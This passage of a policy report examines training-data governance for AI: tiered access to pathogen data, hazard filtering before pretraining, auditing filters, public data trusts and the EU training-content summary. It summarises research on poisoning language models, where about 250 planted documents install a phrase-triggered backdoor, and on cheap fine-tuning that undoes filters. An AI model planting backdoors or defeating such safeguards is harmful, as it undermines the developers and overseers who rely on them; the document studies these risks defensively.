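Data is easy to copy and many people can use it at once, so identity checks and security depend on preventing the first leak. They also do little about poisoning, because attackers can plant malicious data on public web pages. Filtering and reporting can address data that is already public, but only at developers who comply. Restricting access is therefore most promising for data that is hazardous, expensive to produce and not yet widely available.

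### Restricted tiers for biological data

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels for pathogen data, with stricter controls for data more likely to help an AI model design a dangerous pathogen.

They base the proposal partly on experiments with specialised biological models. The developers of ESM3, which generates proteins, and Evo 2, which models genomes, left certain virus data out of training, and both models then did worse on tasks involving those viruses. When other researchers fine-tuned Evo 2 on viruses that infect humans, it got better at predicting unseen sequences from such viruses and at predicting which variants of the COVID-19 virus would evade immunity.

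The UK's AI Security Institute has since tested the same safeguard on protein models that anyone can download. Its *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) reports that withholding data was effective and selective, but that the protection did not necessarily survive fine-tuning. The main reason for controlling the data itself is that a developer's decision to withhold it may achieve little if other people can download it and train the model on it.

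| Level | Data | Access | Examples of safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Everything not listed below, which is most biological data | Open, with optional monitoring | None required |
| 1 | Sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect eukaryotes, such as animals and plants | Managed access | Access logs, download limits, alerts for unusual use |
| 2 | Data on traits such as host range, for virus families that could cause animal pandemics | Accredited users | Hardware keys, watermarks |
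| 3 | Data on traits such as transmissibility and immune evasion, for virus families likely to infect humans | Approved uses | Trusted research environments, decoy data |
| 4 | Data on variants with traits enhanced beyond known natural strains, for families likely to cause human pandemics | Users screened in advance | The same, plus facial recognition and a record of the data's origin |

At levels 3 and 4, researchers would work in a trusted research environment, a secure system that holds the data. They would send in their code, which would run on isolated computers, and staff would check the results before releasing them. Researchers could not take away the weights of a model trained on the most hazardous data. Health researchers already analyse patient records in such environments, for instance through OpenSAFELY in England, but these systems do not handle large-scale AI training. Bloomfield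 and colleagues want Congress to fund a shared platform so that small laboratories can comply.

An independent Pathogen Data Board would write the rules. Scientists would classify their data before collecting it, a committee would review the classification by a guaranteed deadline, and the scientists could appeal. The rules would cover private companies as well as recipients of government grants. During a major outbreak, when fast sharing matters most, policymakers would lift the restrictions on data about the pathogen causing it.

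The proposal covers only newly created data, so virus sequences already in public databases would stay there. It also assumes that a model needs laboratory measurements to predict traits such as transmissibility. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that several models predict viral fitness (how well a virus reproduces) from sequences alone. If that approach proves powerful enough, much of the dangerous knowledge may already be public, and Bloomfield and colleagues would have to revise the proposal's levels.

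Supporters have had more success winning endorsements than changing the law. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 100 researchers backed action against the misuse of biological AI after a conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering. Pannu (2025), who helped design the levels, asked Congress to have the White House science office develop a framework for biological data controls.

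In July 2026, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) prohibited federal funding for the riskiest experiments. It applies when researchers plan to create a dangerous agent they designed on a computer. According to the Congressional Research Service, it does not prohibit purely computational work unless an "entity of concern", such as a hostile country, is involved. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the science office will convene a group to monitor advances that combine AI and biology. The Congressional Research Service's overview of federal policy, updated in November 2026, describes no requirement for tiered access to pathogen data.

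The Web of Biological Data Act, a bill introduced in June 2026, would streamline US researchers' access to biological data, according to *Congress Takes Steps to Make Biological Data a Strategic National Resource* (2026), a press release from NSCEB, a congressional biotechnology commission. Judd (2026) argues that combining federal datasets creates new dangers, because records that are harmless separately may together identify patients or reveal how to reconstruct a pathogen's characteristics. Easier access for researchers can be compatible with limiting these dangers, since tiered access would let agencies combine the data without opening all of it to everyone.

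The effect on scientific checking would depend heavily on how well the system worked. A team that wanted to repeat a study using level 3 data would need the same approval as the original team, and could not simply download the files. The US National Institutes of Health has a similar system to protect genetic privacy, whose committees can take months to decide on a request, and scientists have complained that some decisions seem arbitrary. But approved teams would all work with the same data and software, and some research environments publish a log of every job run on the real data. A second team could use such a log to learn about analyses that the first had run but never reported.

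### Data and computing power as points of control

AISI notes that specialised biological models are typically smaller than frontier language models. A law that covers only models trained with vast computing power would therefore miss many of them.

Computing power is in several ways easier to control than data. Advanced chips are physical objects from a highly concentrated supply chain, and a large training run needs a data centre that is hard to hide. While one developer is using a chip, another cannot. Regulators can also measure computing power without looking at any training data. But restrictions on chips apply equally to a model for weather forecasting and one for weapons design. Hausenloy and colleagues add that nobody can yet reliably monitor what developers do with the chips they have, and that regulators must keep lowering their thresholds as training methods become more efficient.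 Data controls can target a particular subject, provided that the regulator can find the data.

Gupta, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric AI Governance*, argue that thresholds for regulating models should take data into account. Existing thresholds are based on the number of calculations used in training, 10^25 in the EU and 10^26 in a 2023 US executive order. Gupta and colleagues estimated that the largest models of the time, including GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5, fell between the two, so the same model could face extra rules in France but not in the United States.

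They argue mainly that small models can match or beat large ones with the right data. For example, a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 overtook GPT-3.5 at answering questions after researchers trained it to use retrieved documents. In another comparison, an image model with 170 million parameters scored 81.7 on a test of outlining objects, while a more general model with 3 billion scored 73.4. This second comparison shows that a specialist can outperform a larger generalist, but it does not isolate the effect of data because the two models also differed in design.

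Some of their evidence on efficiency is weaker than it looks. They point out that the accuracy of leading image classifiers rose from 81.8% to 84.4% in under a year, while the number of calculations fell by 42%. That fall is in the calculations a finished model needs to process a single image, whereas the legal thresholds count the calculations needed to train it.

Gupta and colleagues suggest considering both model size and data. A model first needs enough parameters to produce well-formed output, such as grammatical sentences. Beyond that point, they expect better data to improve accuracy more than extra size would. An evaluator would plot the model's fluency and correctness on a risky task, and the developer would then decide whether to shrink the model or remove some of its training data.

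A regulator could not yet apply this threshold, because Gupta and colleagues give no number and leave the definition of a "data point" to future work. Size alone would also be a poor measure. As they observe, a model with trillions of parameters trained only on Shakespeare might never be able to reason about chemical weapons. A threshold based on content faces a problem they call derivation, since a model can combine harmless facts from a physics textbook and a chemistry textbook into instructions for a rocket that appear in neither. Models have become much better at such reasoning since 2024.

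A data-based threshold would help scientists if it led developers to document the sources and contents of their data, as Gupta and colleagues recommend. It would also be harder to enforce than a limit on computing power, since someone would have to examine the data to confirm whether a model had crossed the threshold.

### Public data trusts

Other proposals would restrict access to give the public more power over AI companies. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar, 2023) proposes a national trust, whose trustees would manage training data on the public's behalf. The trust would collect web data, hold data from users and paid annotators, and license it all to commercial developers. Developers would pay a share of their revenue, which could support artists and others whose work the models were trained on. The Bennett School at Cambridge (2023) published a version for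 the UK that would add material from the BBC and the British Library.

The trust would have little bargaining power if developers could secretly use other data, so Chan and colleagues propose a three-part check. To confirm that a developer used the trust's data, the trust would hide phrases in the data, each paired with a secret key. A model trained on the data should respond to a phrase with its key. Chan and colleagues are unsure whether such pairs can be planted reliably without the developer noticing or the model getting worse. A developer that also trained on its own data could still pass this test.

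To show that it had used no other data, the developer would give the trust checkpoints from the training run and a record of the data used between them. The trust would rerun selected stretches of training and compare the results with the checkpoints. Checking every stretch would mean repeating the whole training run, and Chan and colleagues knew of no way to choose a sample that guaranteed catching a forged record.

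The trust would also need to confirm that the developer released the same model it had submitted for checking. It could give the developer's cloud provider a short code computed from the approved weights, and the provider would refuse to run a model whose weights did not match the code. This would not work if the developer owned the hardware. In that case, if the trust had a copy of the approved weights, it could compare that model's responses with those of the public model. Chan and colleagues see little the trust could do without a copy.

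The data trust proposal treats a ban on web scraping as infeasible because researchers and archives also rely on scraping. A law could instead require developers to get the trust's permission before using scraped data for commercial training. Developers might also join voluntarily to earn a certificate, like a Fair Trade label, or to reduce their legal risk. The trust would need protection from both corporate and political influence, since a government could press it to remove embarrassing facts from the data.

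Public bodies already share data for AI, but most examples so far are meant to increase supply. The OECD's *UK National Data Library (NDL)* (2026) describes a British project to make public-sector data available to businesses and researchers. The GovLab's *Data Commons for Generative Artificial Intelligence* lists 60 collections of shared data from more than 20 countries. Some shared collections do restrict access. *Commons-Based Data Set Governance for AI* (Tarkowski and Warso, 2024) cites HathiTrust, which lets researchers analyse library books by computer without releasing the books for ordinary reading.

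A data trust could be very useful for scientific checking. Chan and colleagues would restrict only commercial developers, so academics could study the same collection companies used. The trust could also reduce train-test overlap by keeping important test questions out of that collection. It would still have to look for reworded questions like those Spiesberger and colleagues found in Olmo 3's data.

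### Synthetic data and data-efficient training

All of these controls depend on developers needing data from somebody else. A developer that generates its own data has no vendor to check its identity and does not need a trust's licence. More efficient training methods would add to the problem by letting developers use smaller datasets, which they could assemble in secret. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that these trends cast doubt on whether data governance can remain effective for frontier models. In 2024 they did not consider synthetic data a viable alternative to human data. It has since become a substantial part of training data. OpenAI, for example, used several earlier models to generate data for GPT-6 Astra.

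They reply that synthetic data has to come from a model. If regulation has kept that model from acquiring a dangerous capability, the model should be unable to generate data that gives another model that capability. The main risk would then come from unregulated models, which is why they call for comprehensive rules and international coordination. They also argue that the quality and origin of each item matter more when developers need less data.

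The first part of this reply is too optimistic. A developer can have a model attempt a problem thousands of times, keep only the answers that pass an automatic test, and train the next model on those. The selected answers are better than the first model's usual answers, so the next model can surpass the first. This works well for mathematics and programming, where software can check the answers, and a model also needs programming skill to carry out cyberattacks. Restricting the supply of human data will do little to stop this kind of training.

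Supply controls are more promising in biology, because computer predictions often cannot establish whether a virus would really spread without an experiment. Bloomfield and colleagues cite the cost and expertise these experiments require as a reason to govern the resulting data. Even in biology, experimental and synthetic data are not fully separate, since their level 1 includes protein structures predicted by other AI models. Chan and colleagues conclude that governments should set up a public trust early, before synthetic data weakens its bargaining position.

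When developers generate their own training data, they hold the most useful records, including which model generated each dataset, what instructions it received and how the developer selected the results. A regulator could use these records to trace a dangerous capability, and a scientist could use them to repeat the work. But Hausenloy and colleagues' security proposal also covers the algorithms used to generate the data, so outsiders could see those algorithms only if the developer agreed or a regulator had the power to grant access.

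## Filtering training data and checking that it was done

Access controls don't help with hazardous material that is already on public web pages, because a developer that crawls the web will collect it. Data filtering means removing chosen kinds of content before training. Developers have long filtered out spam and pornography. More recently, some have tried to remove scientific knowledge that could help someone build a weapon, so that the model never learns it.

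The alternative to filtering is to act after pre-training, by teaching the model to refuse dangerous questions or trying to erase what it has learned. Anyone who can download the weights can usually undo either measure. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that existing safeguards of this kind fail within several hundred fine-tuning steps, and sometimes far fewer.

### How a filter works

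O'Brien and colleagues, who include researchers from AISI and the non-profit EleutherAI, published one of the fullest accounts of a hazard filter. They defined the hazard as the knowledge covered by WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test on subjects such as dual-use virology, rather than as real weapons instructions. The test's questions are related to biological weapons but harmless in themselves. Its creators had also collected 24,453 scientific papers on these subjects and 66,360 on general biology, which gave the team examples of what to remove and what to keep.

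The team then built a keyword screen. A language model read 15,231 of the hazardous papers and listed their technical terms. The team kept a term only if the hazardous papers accounted for at least 40% of its appearances, which left 6,178 terms. Software then flagged every document that contained two or more of them. This kind of search takes very little compute, and it left more than 90% of the documents unflagged.

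A small language model, fine-tuned as a classifier on about 198,000 labelled documents, then gave each flagged document a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it was to be hazardous. Training the classifier only on scientific papers would have worked poorly because the same knowledge can appear in a lecture or a news story, so the team had another model rewrite papers as lectures, articles and exams.

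Someone then has to choose a threshold, the score above which a document is removed. O'Brien and colleagues set it at 0.0105, so even a low score was enough to remove a document. The filter removed about 5% of the documents prepared for the last part of pre-training, compared with 2% at a threshold of 0.5.

Finally, the team trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on filtered data and one on unfiltered data, and tested them all. It used 550 billion tokens for each model, so the amount of training could not explain a difference in scores. Building and running the whole filter added less than 1% to the computation.

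### Missed hazards and lost useful text

Every filter misses some hazardous documents and catches some harmless ones. Recall is the share of hazardous documents it catches, and precision is the share of the documents it catches that are hazardous. Lowering the filter's threshold usually improves recall but reduces precision.

O'Brien and colleagues' keyword screen had a recall of 98%. Its precision was 58% on a test set of scientific papers and their rewritten versions, and 44% once the team added web pages. Precision was probably much lower on the web itself, because hazardous documents are far rarer there than in either test set. A language model judged about 75,000 web documents that the screen had flagged and found relevant knowledge in about 11% of them. The team's strongest filter skipped the classifier and removed everything the screen flagged, about 35 million documents, or 8.4% of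 the 410 million. If the 11% figure holds for all of them, some 30 million were harmless. Many of the removed documents were probably about ordinary medicine, since the keyword list included "bioinformatics", "microcephaly" and "immunosuppressive therapies".

Removing words instead of whole documents preserves more useful text. A page about hydroponic farming may mention a food-borne disease in a single sentence, and deleting the page loses everything else on it. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, trained a classifier that scores each token separately. During training, the model either isn't trained to predict the flagged tokens or is given a blank in their place. Their models were too small to have real weapons skills, so they tried to remove medical knowledge while preserving knowledge of biology. At 521 million parameters, token filtering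 reduced medical knowledge as much as document filtering did, with less damage to biology.

Text lost to filtering may matter more to developers as models grow. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) examines filters for quality, not for hazards, when a developer has plenty of computing power but limited data. It finds that language models can do best with no quality filter. If large models benefit even from poor text, a developer has a commercial reason to set a hazard filter's threshold high so that it removes as little as possible.

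### How well filtering works

The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* scored much lower than the unfiltered model on the hazardous subjects and about the same on everything else. Random guessing would score 25% in both hazard columns of this table.

| Filter | Hazard questions, answers listed | Hazard questions, answers not listed | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
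| Keywords only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Keywords, with the classifier added for the last part of pre-training | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

The filtered models scored close to chance when they could not see the possible answers, so their better scores with the answers listed may partly reflect good guessing. Three larger models could answer 32% of the original questions without seeing the questions. The team excluded those, but subtler clues may remain.

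The team then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on the hazardous papers. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models protected only by post-training methods. But filtering gave no protection when the researchers gave the model the relevant text. A filtered model could answer questions about a paper well when given its abstract, so a model with a search tool could find the information that had been filtered out of its training data. Adding a post-training safeguard helped against supplied text, but no defence withstood supplied text combined with fine-tuning.

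Running 10,000 steps is also inexpensive. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that undoing O'Brien and colleagues' filter would cost less than $100 in computing if the attacker already had suitable data. O'Brien and colleagues think the data would be the main obstacle, since the WMDP datasets and tests, which also cover other subjects, cost over $200,000 to make. Their argument is reasonable where expert knowledge is scattered or hard to find, but weaker where someone has already collected the data and put it online, as with many virus sequences.

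Maiwald and colleagues tested that case with models that learn from protein sequences. They removed viral proteins from the training data and compared models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Filtering hurt the larger models more. The unfiltered models became better at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins as they grew, and the filtered models achieved only 36% of that improvement. For non-viral proteins, they achieved 99% of the unfiltered models' improvement. However, most of the damage was in one family, the retroviruses, and almost none was in the family that includes influenza. Fine-tuning on the removed sequences restored the lost performance for at most about $80, even in the largest model.

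Rathi and Radford also found that filtering works better at larger scales. Their 1.8-billion-parameter model trained with token filtering predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Medicine is a large and distinctive subject, so these results may overstate how well filtering works. A narrow set of weapons-related techniques would be harder to separate from the biology around it.

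A developer can also go further than leaving the text out. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) alternated ordinary training on filtered data with steps that made the model worse at predicting medical text. With a 1-billion-parameter model, an attacker needed more than 20 times as much fine-tuning text to reach the level of an unfiltered model as after filtering alone. However, the developer has to keep the unwanted text and use it during training.

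Anthropic's own experiment had a smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, tried to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered and one on unfiltered data, and replaced the removed documents with others from a larger pool so that both models had the same number. Filtering lowered accuracy on hazardous questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Anthropic describes this as a 33% reduction because it counts only accuracy above the 25% expected from guessing. Scores on the tests of harmless abilities did not fall significantly. Since the unfiltered model scored not far above chance, the experiment provides little evidence about how filtering would affect a model with substantial weapons knowledge.

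The same study shows that an auditor could choose the wrong filter by relying on test scores alone. Chen and colleagues compared six classifiers on documents that a language model had written for the purpose. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions did best, scoring 0.96 on a scale that combines precision and recall. Yet when the team added it as a second check after a cheaper classifier, the model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on hazardous questions than one trained with no filter. They suspect that real web pages differed too much from the artificial test documents.

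Filtering works better against some harms than others. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, conclude that it can durably remove knowledge of whole scientific fields but not simpler tendencies, such as toxic language or a willingness to comply with harmful requests. They also cite disappointing results for more specialised scientific topics. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise facts come from a few documents, whereas a model can pick up a tendency from almost anywhere. Image generators show a similar pattern in *No Safe Dose* (2026), which found that they still produced some unsafe images after training on a collection in which labelling software had found none. Later fine-tuning on safe, attractive pictures could weaken the effect of filtering. Cybersecurity is particularly hard to filter for because attacking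 a system takes much the same knowledge as defending it.

### What developers say they filter

Frontier developers say that they filter their training data but rarely explain how. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra says its training data went through "safety filtering". The only techniques it names are for content that is illegal under EU law, and it says these "may include" keyword rules, classifiers and hash-matching, which compares files with a list of known illegal ones. Published virology papers are legal, so this part of the summary doesn't reveal whether OpenAI removed any. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 mentions "several data cleaning and filtering methods, including deduplication and classification".

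OpenAI was more specific about gpt-oss, its 2025 open-weight model. According to the model card, quoted in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), the company filtered the pre-training data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". Casper and colleagues cite a later study, involving OpenAI researchers, that found this filtering ineffective. They cannot say why it failed when O'Brien and colleagues' filter succeeded, partly because model cards often omit how much data the developer removed and how much computing power the filtering used.

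Smaller developers may have no filters for specific hazards. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing duplicates, unnecessary personal data and sexual content, and leaves "tailored proactive detection for individual harms" to future versions. All of these companies could truthfully say that they filter their training data for safety. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, one of the researchers behind *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that the large companies could easily do this kind of work, "and who knows if they do it".

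### Making filtering compulsory

As part of a wider framework for controlling data, Hausenloy and colleagues would require developers to filter both pre-training and post-training data. Government safety agencies would write the criteria, and auditors with access to the data would check that the filter worked. Hausenloy and colleagues expect the main objection to be cost, since running a large language model over trillions of tokens is expensive, so they suggest using smaller specialised models. Later results support them on this point, at least for a single subject. As a softer alternative, governments could negotiate voluntary partnerships with developers.

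They also argue that a mandate already has some legal basis in the EU AI Act, because the Act sets minimum quality requirements for training data. But those requirements apply to high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants, and not to general-purpose models as such. Setting the criteria is a bigger difficulty, because a vague rule against "harmful content" would let developers carry on as they are, while a precise one would need regular revision by biologists, chemists and security experts as the science changed.

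China already has compulsory rules on what training data may contain. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require providers of public services to use data from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, and have consent or another legal basis for using personal information. More detailed tests come from TC260-003, a technical document of February 2024 that became the basis for the national standard GB/T 45654-2025, in force since November 2025. A provider has to check each source before collecting data from it, and must reject the source if more than 5% of its content is illegal or harmful. It then tests the combined data in two ways:

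- People review at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, and at least 96% must pass.
- Software using keywords and classifiers checks a random sample of at least 10% of the data, and at least 98% must pass.

The provider runs these tests itself or hires an assessor, and submits the results when it registers its service with the Cyberspace Administration of China. The regulator can refuse registration, which gives it some oversight. But the rules address different hazards from the experiments above. The document lists 31 risks, including subversion of state power, ethnic hatred, discrimination and infringement of business secrets, and an ordinary virology paper would pass. The pass rates also allow many bad items through. A provider could find 160 among 4,000 and still meet the 96% standard. At that rate, a corpus of 10 billion documents would include 400 million bad ones.

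### What a random sample can show

Finding no hazardous documents in a random sample is weak evidence that a rare hazard is absent from the whole corpus. Suppose a reviewer reads 4,000 random documents from a corpus of 10 billion and finds nothing hazardous. If a share *p* of the corpus is hazardous, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^4,000, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.075%. The reviewer can therefore be 95% confident only that the corpus contains no more than about 7.5 million hazardous documents.

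Such a sample may not reveal whether anyone ran a filter. If the raw corpus contained a million hazardous documents, or one in 10,000, a filter with 98% recall would leave 20,000 of them. A sample of 4,000 documents from the filtered corpus would almost certainly contain none, but a sample of the same size from the unfiltered corpus would also contain none about two-thirds of the time.

An attacker may need only a small number of documents to poison a model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters on data that included planted documents. About 250 were enough to create a backdoor that made a model produce gibberish whenever its input contained a certain phrase. The number stayed roughly the same even though the largest model trained on more than 20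 times as much clean text as the smallest. Many researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models much harder to poison.

A random sample of 4,000 documents from 10 billion has about a one in 10,000 chance of including any of those 250. To have a 95% chance of including at least one, a reviewer would need to sample about 120 million. China's automated test covers a billion documents in a corpus of this size and would typically include about 25 of the 250. That would help only if the software recognised them as malicious, and even then the provider could pass with 20 million failures in the sample.

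Hausenloy and colleagues present filtering as a defence against poisoning. It should catch crude attempts but is less reliable when planted text looks harmless. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso and colleagues, 2026) showed that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

The figure of 250 comes from a simple backdoor in models smaller than today's frontier models, and a more complicated behaviour might take more documents. It does not mean that 250 stray papers would teach a model to design a weapon. Nobody has established how many hazardous documents a filter can safely miss, and the number probably depends on the subject and the size of the model. A sampling test with a fixed pass rate therefore relies on a threshold that nobody has measured.

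### Checking a developer's claim

An outsider checking whether a developer filtered its data effectively should begin with the filter's criteria. These include the definition of the hazard, the threshold, the languages and training stages it covered, and whether it covered synthetic text as well as web pages. O'Brien and colleagues worked mainly with English text, and a filter like theirs could miss the same knowledge in Russian or Chinese.

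The outsider also needs the filter's error rates, measured on real documents that experts have labelled. Chen and colleagues had trouble with artificial examples, so it would be sensible for auditors to supply some of the test documents themselves. They could add known hazardous papers, in several languages and formats, to a copy of the raw data and count how many the filter removed. The developer should not see these papers beforehand, or it could tune the filter to catch them.

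Samples of the text would show whether the reported error rates are plausible. Removed documents are fairly easy to assess, because a few hundred are enough for a good estimate of how much harmless material the filter discarded. Missed hazards are so rare that a random sample of the remaining text will seldom contain any, so auditors would do better to concentrate on documents that the classifier scored just below the threshold. They would also have to search separately among documents that the keyword screen cleared, which made up more than 90% of the total in *Deep Ignorance*, because the classifier never scored them.

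None of this shows that filtering changed the model. To show that, the outsider needs matched models, trained in the same way with and without the filter. O'Brien and colleagues did all their pre-training runs under a computing contract worth $476,000. Training a second frontier model would cost far more, and the unfiltered model would be the more dangerous of the two. The practical option is to train a much smaller pair with the developer's actual filter and data. Rathi and Radford's results suggest that this would understate the benefit at full scale. But Casper and colleagues point out that larger models may learn more from each document, which would make the few hazardous documents a filter missed matter more. A series of pairs at increasing sizes would give better evidence than a single pair.

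Even an auditor satisfied on all these points would still need proof that the developer trained its commercial model on the filtered data.

### Keeping the hazard list secret

Publishing everything an outsider needs to check the filtering would defeat the filter's purpose. The removed documents are sensitive, and so is the list of hazardous terms, because people could use it to decide what to search for. The classifier is sensitive too, because someone could run it over a public web archive to find the same material. Publishing the exact rules would also help people trying to poison the training data, who could test their documents against the filter before planting them.

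O'Brien and colleagues dealt with this by setting different levels of access for different materials. Anyone can download their models and filtering code, and the paper prints 100 random terms from the keyword list. Researchers must apply for access to the hazardous papers that the WMDP team collected. The web text that the filter removed remains private, even though O'Brien and colleagues consider its subject fairly harmless. Another laboratory can therefore repeat much of the experiment but cannot examine the filter's mistakes directly.

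A laboratory that studies filtering on a harmless subject, as Rathi and Radford did with medicine, can publish every keyword and every removed document. But such a study cannot confirm that a particular company's weapons filter works, because a method that removes medical text well may miss a few specialised papers on enhancing a virus.

That confirmation has to come from people who are allowed to see the hazardous material. A government agency could hold the detailed criteria and test documents, clear a small number of auditors to use them, and change some of the documents for each audit. The agency would still have to share enough of the criteria for developers to build their filters. The public would also have to trust auditors whose evidence it could not examine. Developers could make that trust easier by publishing figures that reveal nothing sensitive, such as the share of text removed,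 the recall on the auditors' test documents, and the scores of a matched pair of models. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra contains none of these figures.

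## The European Union's public summary of training content

The legal basis for OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra is Article 53(1)(d) of the EU AI Act. It requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model, meaning the organisation that places the model on the EU market, to publish "a sufficiently detailed summary" of the content it used for training. The summary must follow a template from the AI Office, the European Commission body that enforces the Act's rules on these models. This summary is a form of documentation, the most limited of the four degrees of openness.

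### The legal duty

Recital 107, one of the explanatory passages before the Act's articles, partly explains what "sufficiently detailed" means. The summary should be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed". It should help copyright holders and others enforce their rights, while taking account of trade secrets. Much of the later disagreement comes from this attempt to satisfy both aims.

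The European Commission issued the template in July 2025, after a consultation that drew more than 430 responses. The Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that providers must use it, even if they release their models under open-source licences. Since 2 August 2025, providers have had to publish the summary by the day a model reaches the EU market. For models already on the market by that date, they have until 2 August 2027. The AI Office has been able to enforce the duty since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

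The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) lists the interests that the summary should serve, starting with copyright and then data protection. The summary should also let companies that build products on a model judge how diverse its data are, and let competitors see whether a developer trained on another model's output. The list includes scientific research as well, and the Commission hopes the summaries will help academics evaluate a model's limitations and the risks associated with its data.

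The Commission asked for specific details only where someone needs them to exercise a right under EU law. An author deciding whether to sue can meet that test more easily than a scientist trying to measure train-test overlap. The AI Office may check whether a provider filled in the template correctly, but it will not check whether particular works were in the training data.

### The template, field by field

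The template covers every stage of training, from pre-training to post-training. It does not cover documents that a finished model looks up while answering a question, unless the model also learns from them.

| Part of the template | What the provider must state | What it may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Its name and contact details, the model's name and version, any model it modified, and the date of EU release | |
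| Types and amounts of data | A size band and a general description for text, images, audio and video; the latest collection date; languages | Exact sizes and the mix of sources |
| Public datasets | The name of each "large" dataset and a link to it, and a general description of the others | Names of smaller datasets |
| Licensed datasets | Whether it has licences from rightsholders, and for which types of data | Who granted the licences, and for what |
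| Other private datasets | Names, if publicly known; otherwise a general description | Names that are not publicly known |
| Crawled data | The crawlers' names, purposes and behaviour, the collection period, the kinds of website, and the most-scraped domains | Individual pages and less-scraped domains |
| User data | Whether it used people's interactions with its models or its other services, and which services | The amount |
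| Synthetic data | Which models generated the data, with information about any that are not on the market | The amount and the instructions given to the models |
| Other sources | A description of anything else, such as digitised books or examples labelled by paid workers | |
| Processing | How it respected copyright opt-outs, and its general measures against illegal content | Specific methods, and how it selected data to improve the model |

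The size bands are wide. For text, they are less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion, so the largest dataset in the middle band could be 10,000 times the size of the smallest. Olmo 3's pre-training mix of roughly 6 trillion tokens would fall in the same band as a dataset of 2 billion. The boundaries are 1 million and 1 billion for images, and 10,000 and 1 million hours for audio and video. Providers report the size after cleaning the data, so readers cannot work out how much filtering removed.

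A public dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of the same type that the provider used, so a provider will never have to name more than 33 datasets for each type.

For crawled data, a provider must list the top 10% of domains, ranked by how much content it took from each. Small and medium-sized companies can list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. The MLex article *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* reported uncertainty about the scope of this requirement.

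Under the template, the list of domains covers only pages that the provider crawled itself or paid someone else to crawl. Common Crawl's archive counts as a public dataset, so a provider that takes all its web pages from there has to name and link to the archive but not list the domains. If two developers trained on the same newspaper's articles, one using its own crawler and the other using Common Crawl, only the first would have to name the newspaper.

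The Commission also recommends that providers tell rightsholders, on request, whether they trained on protected content from a domain missing from the list. This would be a basic form of membership access, but it is voluntary.

A provider that keeps training its model must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the new data materially change it. One summary can cover several models only if its content would be identical for all. Otherwise, a model built on an earlier one needs its own summary, which need only describe the additional data and link to the original summary.

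### The more exacting blueprint

The think tank Open Future and Mozilla had proposed a more demanding blueprint for the template. In *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough*, Open Future credits the Commission with adopting much of its framework, including the range of interests, the coverage of all training stages and the categories of data source. Its main complaint is that the Commission settled for broad ranges instead of the precise figures on dataset size and composition that the blueprint called for.

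The Commission defends its choice as a balance between fundamental rights, including the protection of confidential business information. It asked for the most detail about public datasets, because their contents are already public, and for little about licensed data, because the rightsholders know what they licensed. It did not ask for the exact mix of sources, to protect the way developers select and combine their data.

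The argument for secrecy is strongest for the mix of training data, which a competitor could copy. It is weaker for licensed data. The Commission's definition of a licence includes deals with content aggregators and collecting societies. An individual author may not know that one of these has licensed her work, and a scientist is not a party to the contracts. Developers also used to publish such information. Open Future's *Advancing Training Data Transparency in the EU AI Act* (2024) points out that OpenAI disclosed the exact composition of GPT-3's training data but nothing comparable for GPT-4.

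Precise figures would help a scientist compare models or build a similar dataset, but they would be less useful for judging the developer's conduct. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, argues that disclosure will not produce accountability while the practices, standards and reasons behind AI systems stay hidden. A provider could fill in the blueprint perfectly without explaining why it chose one source over another or who objected. This is another example of the specification gap that Shen and colleagues describe.

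### Grading the summaries

*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) introduces a way to grade the summaries on two scales. The transparency scale measures whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct, and the usefulness scale measures whether people can find it, understand it and act on it. Blankvoort and Pandit work at the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, which publishes the grades online, and Gahntz works at Mozilla.

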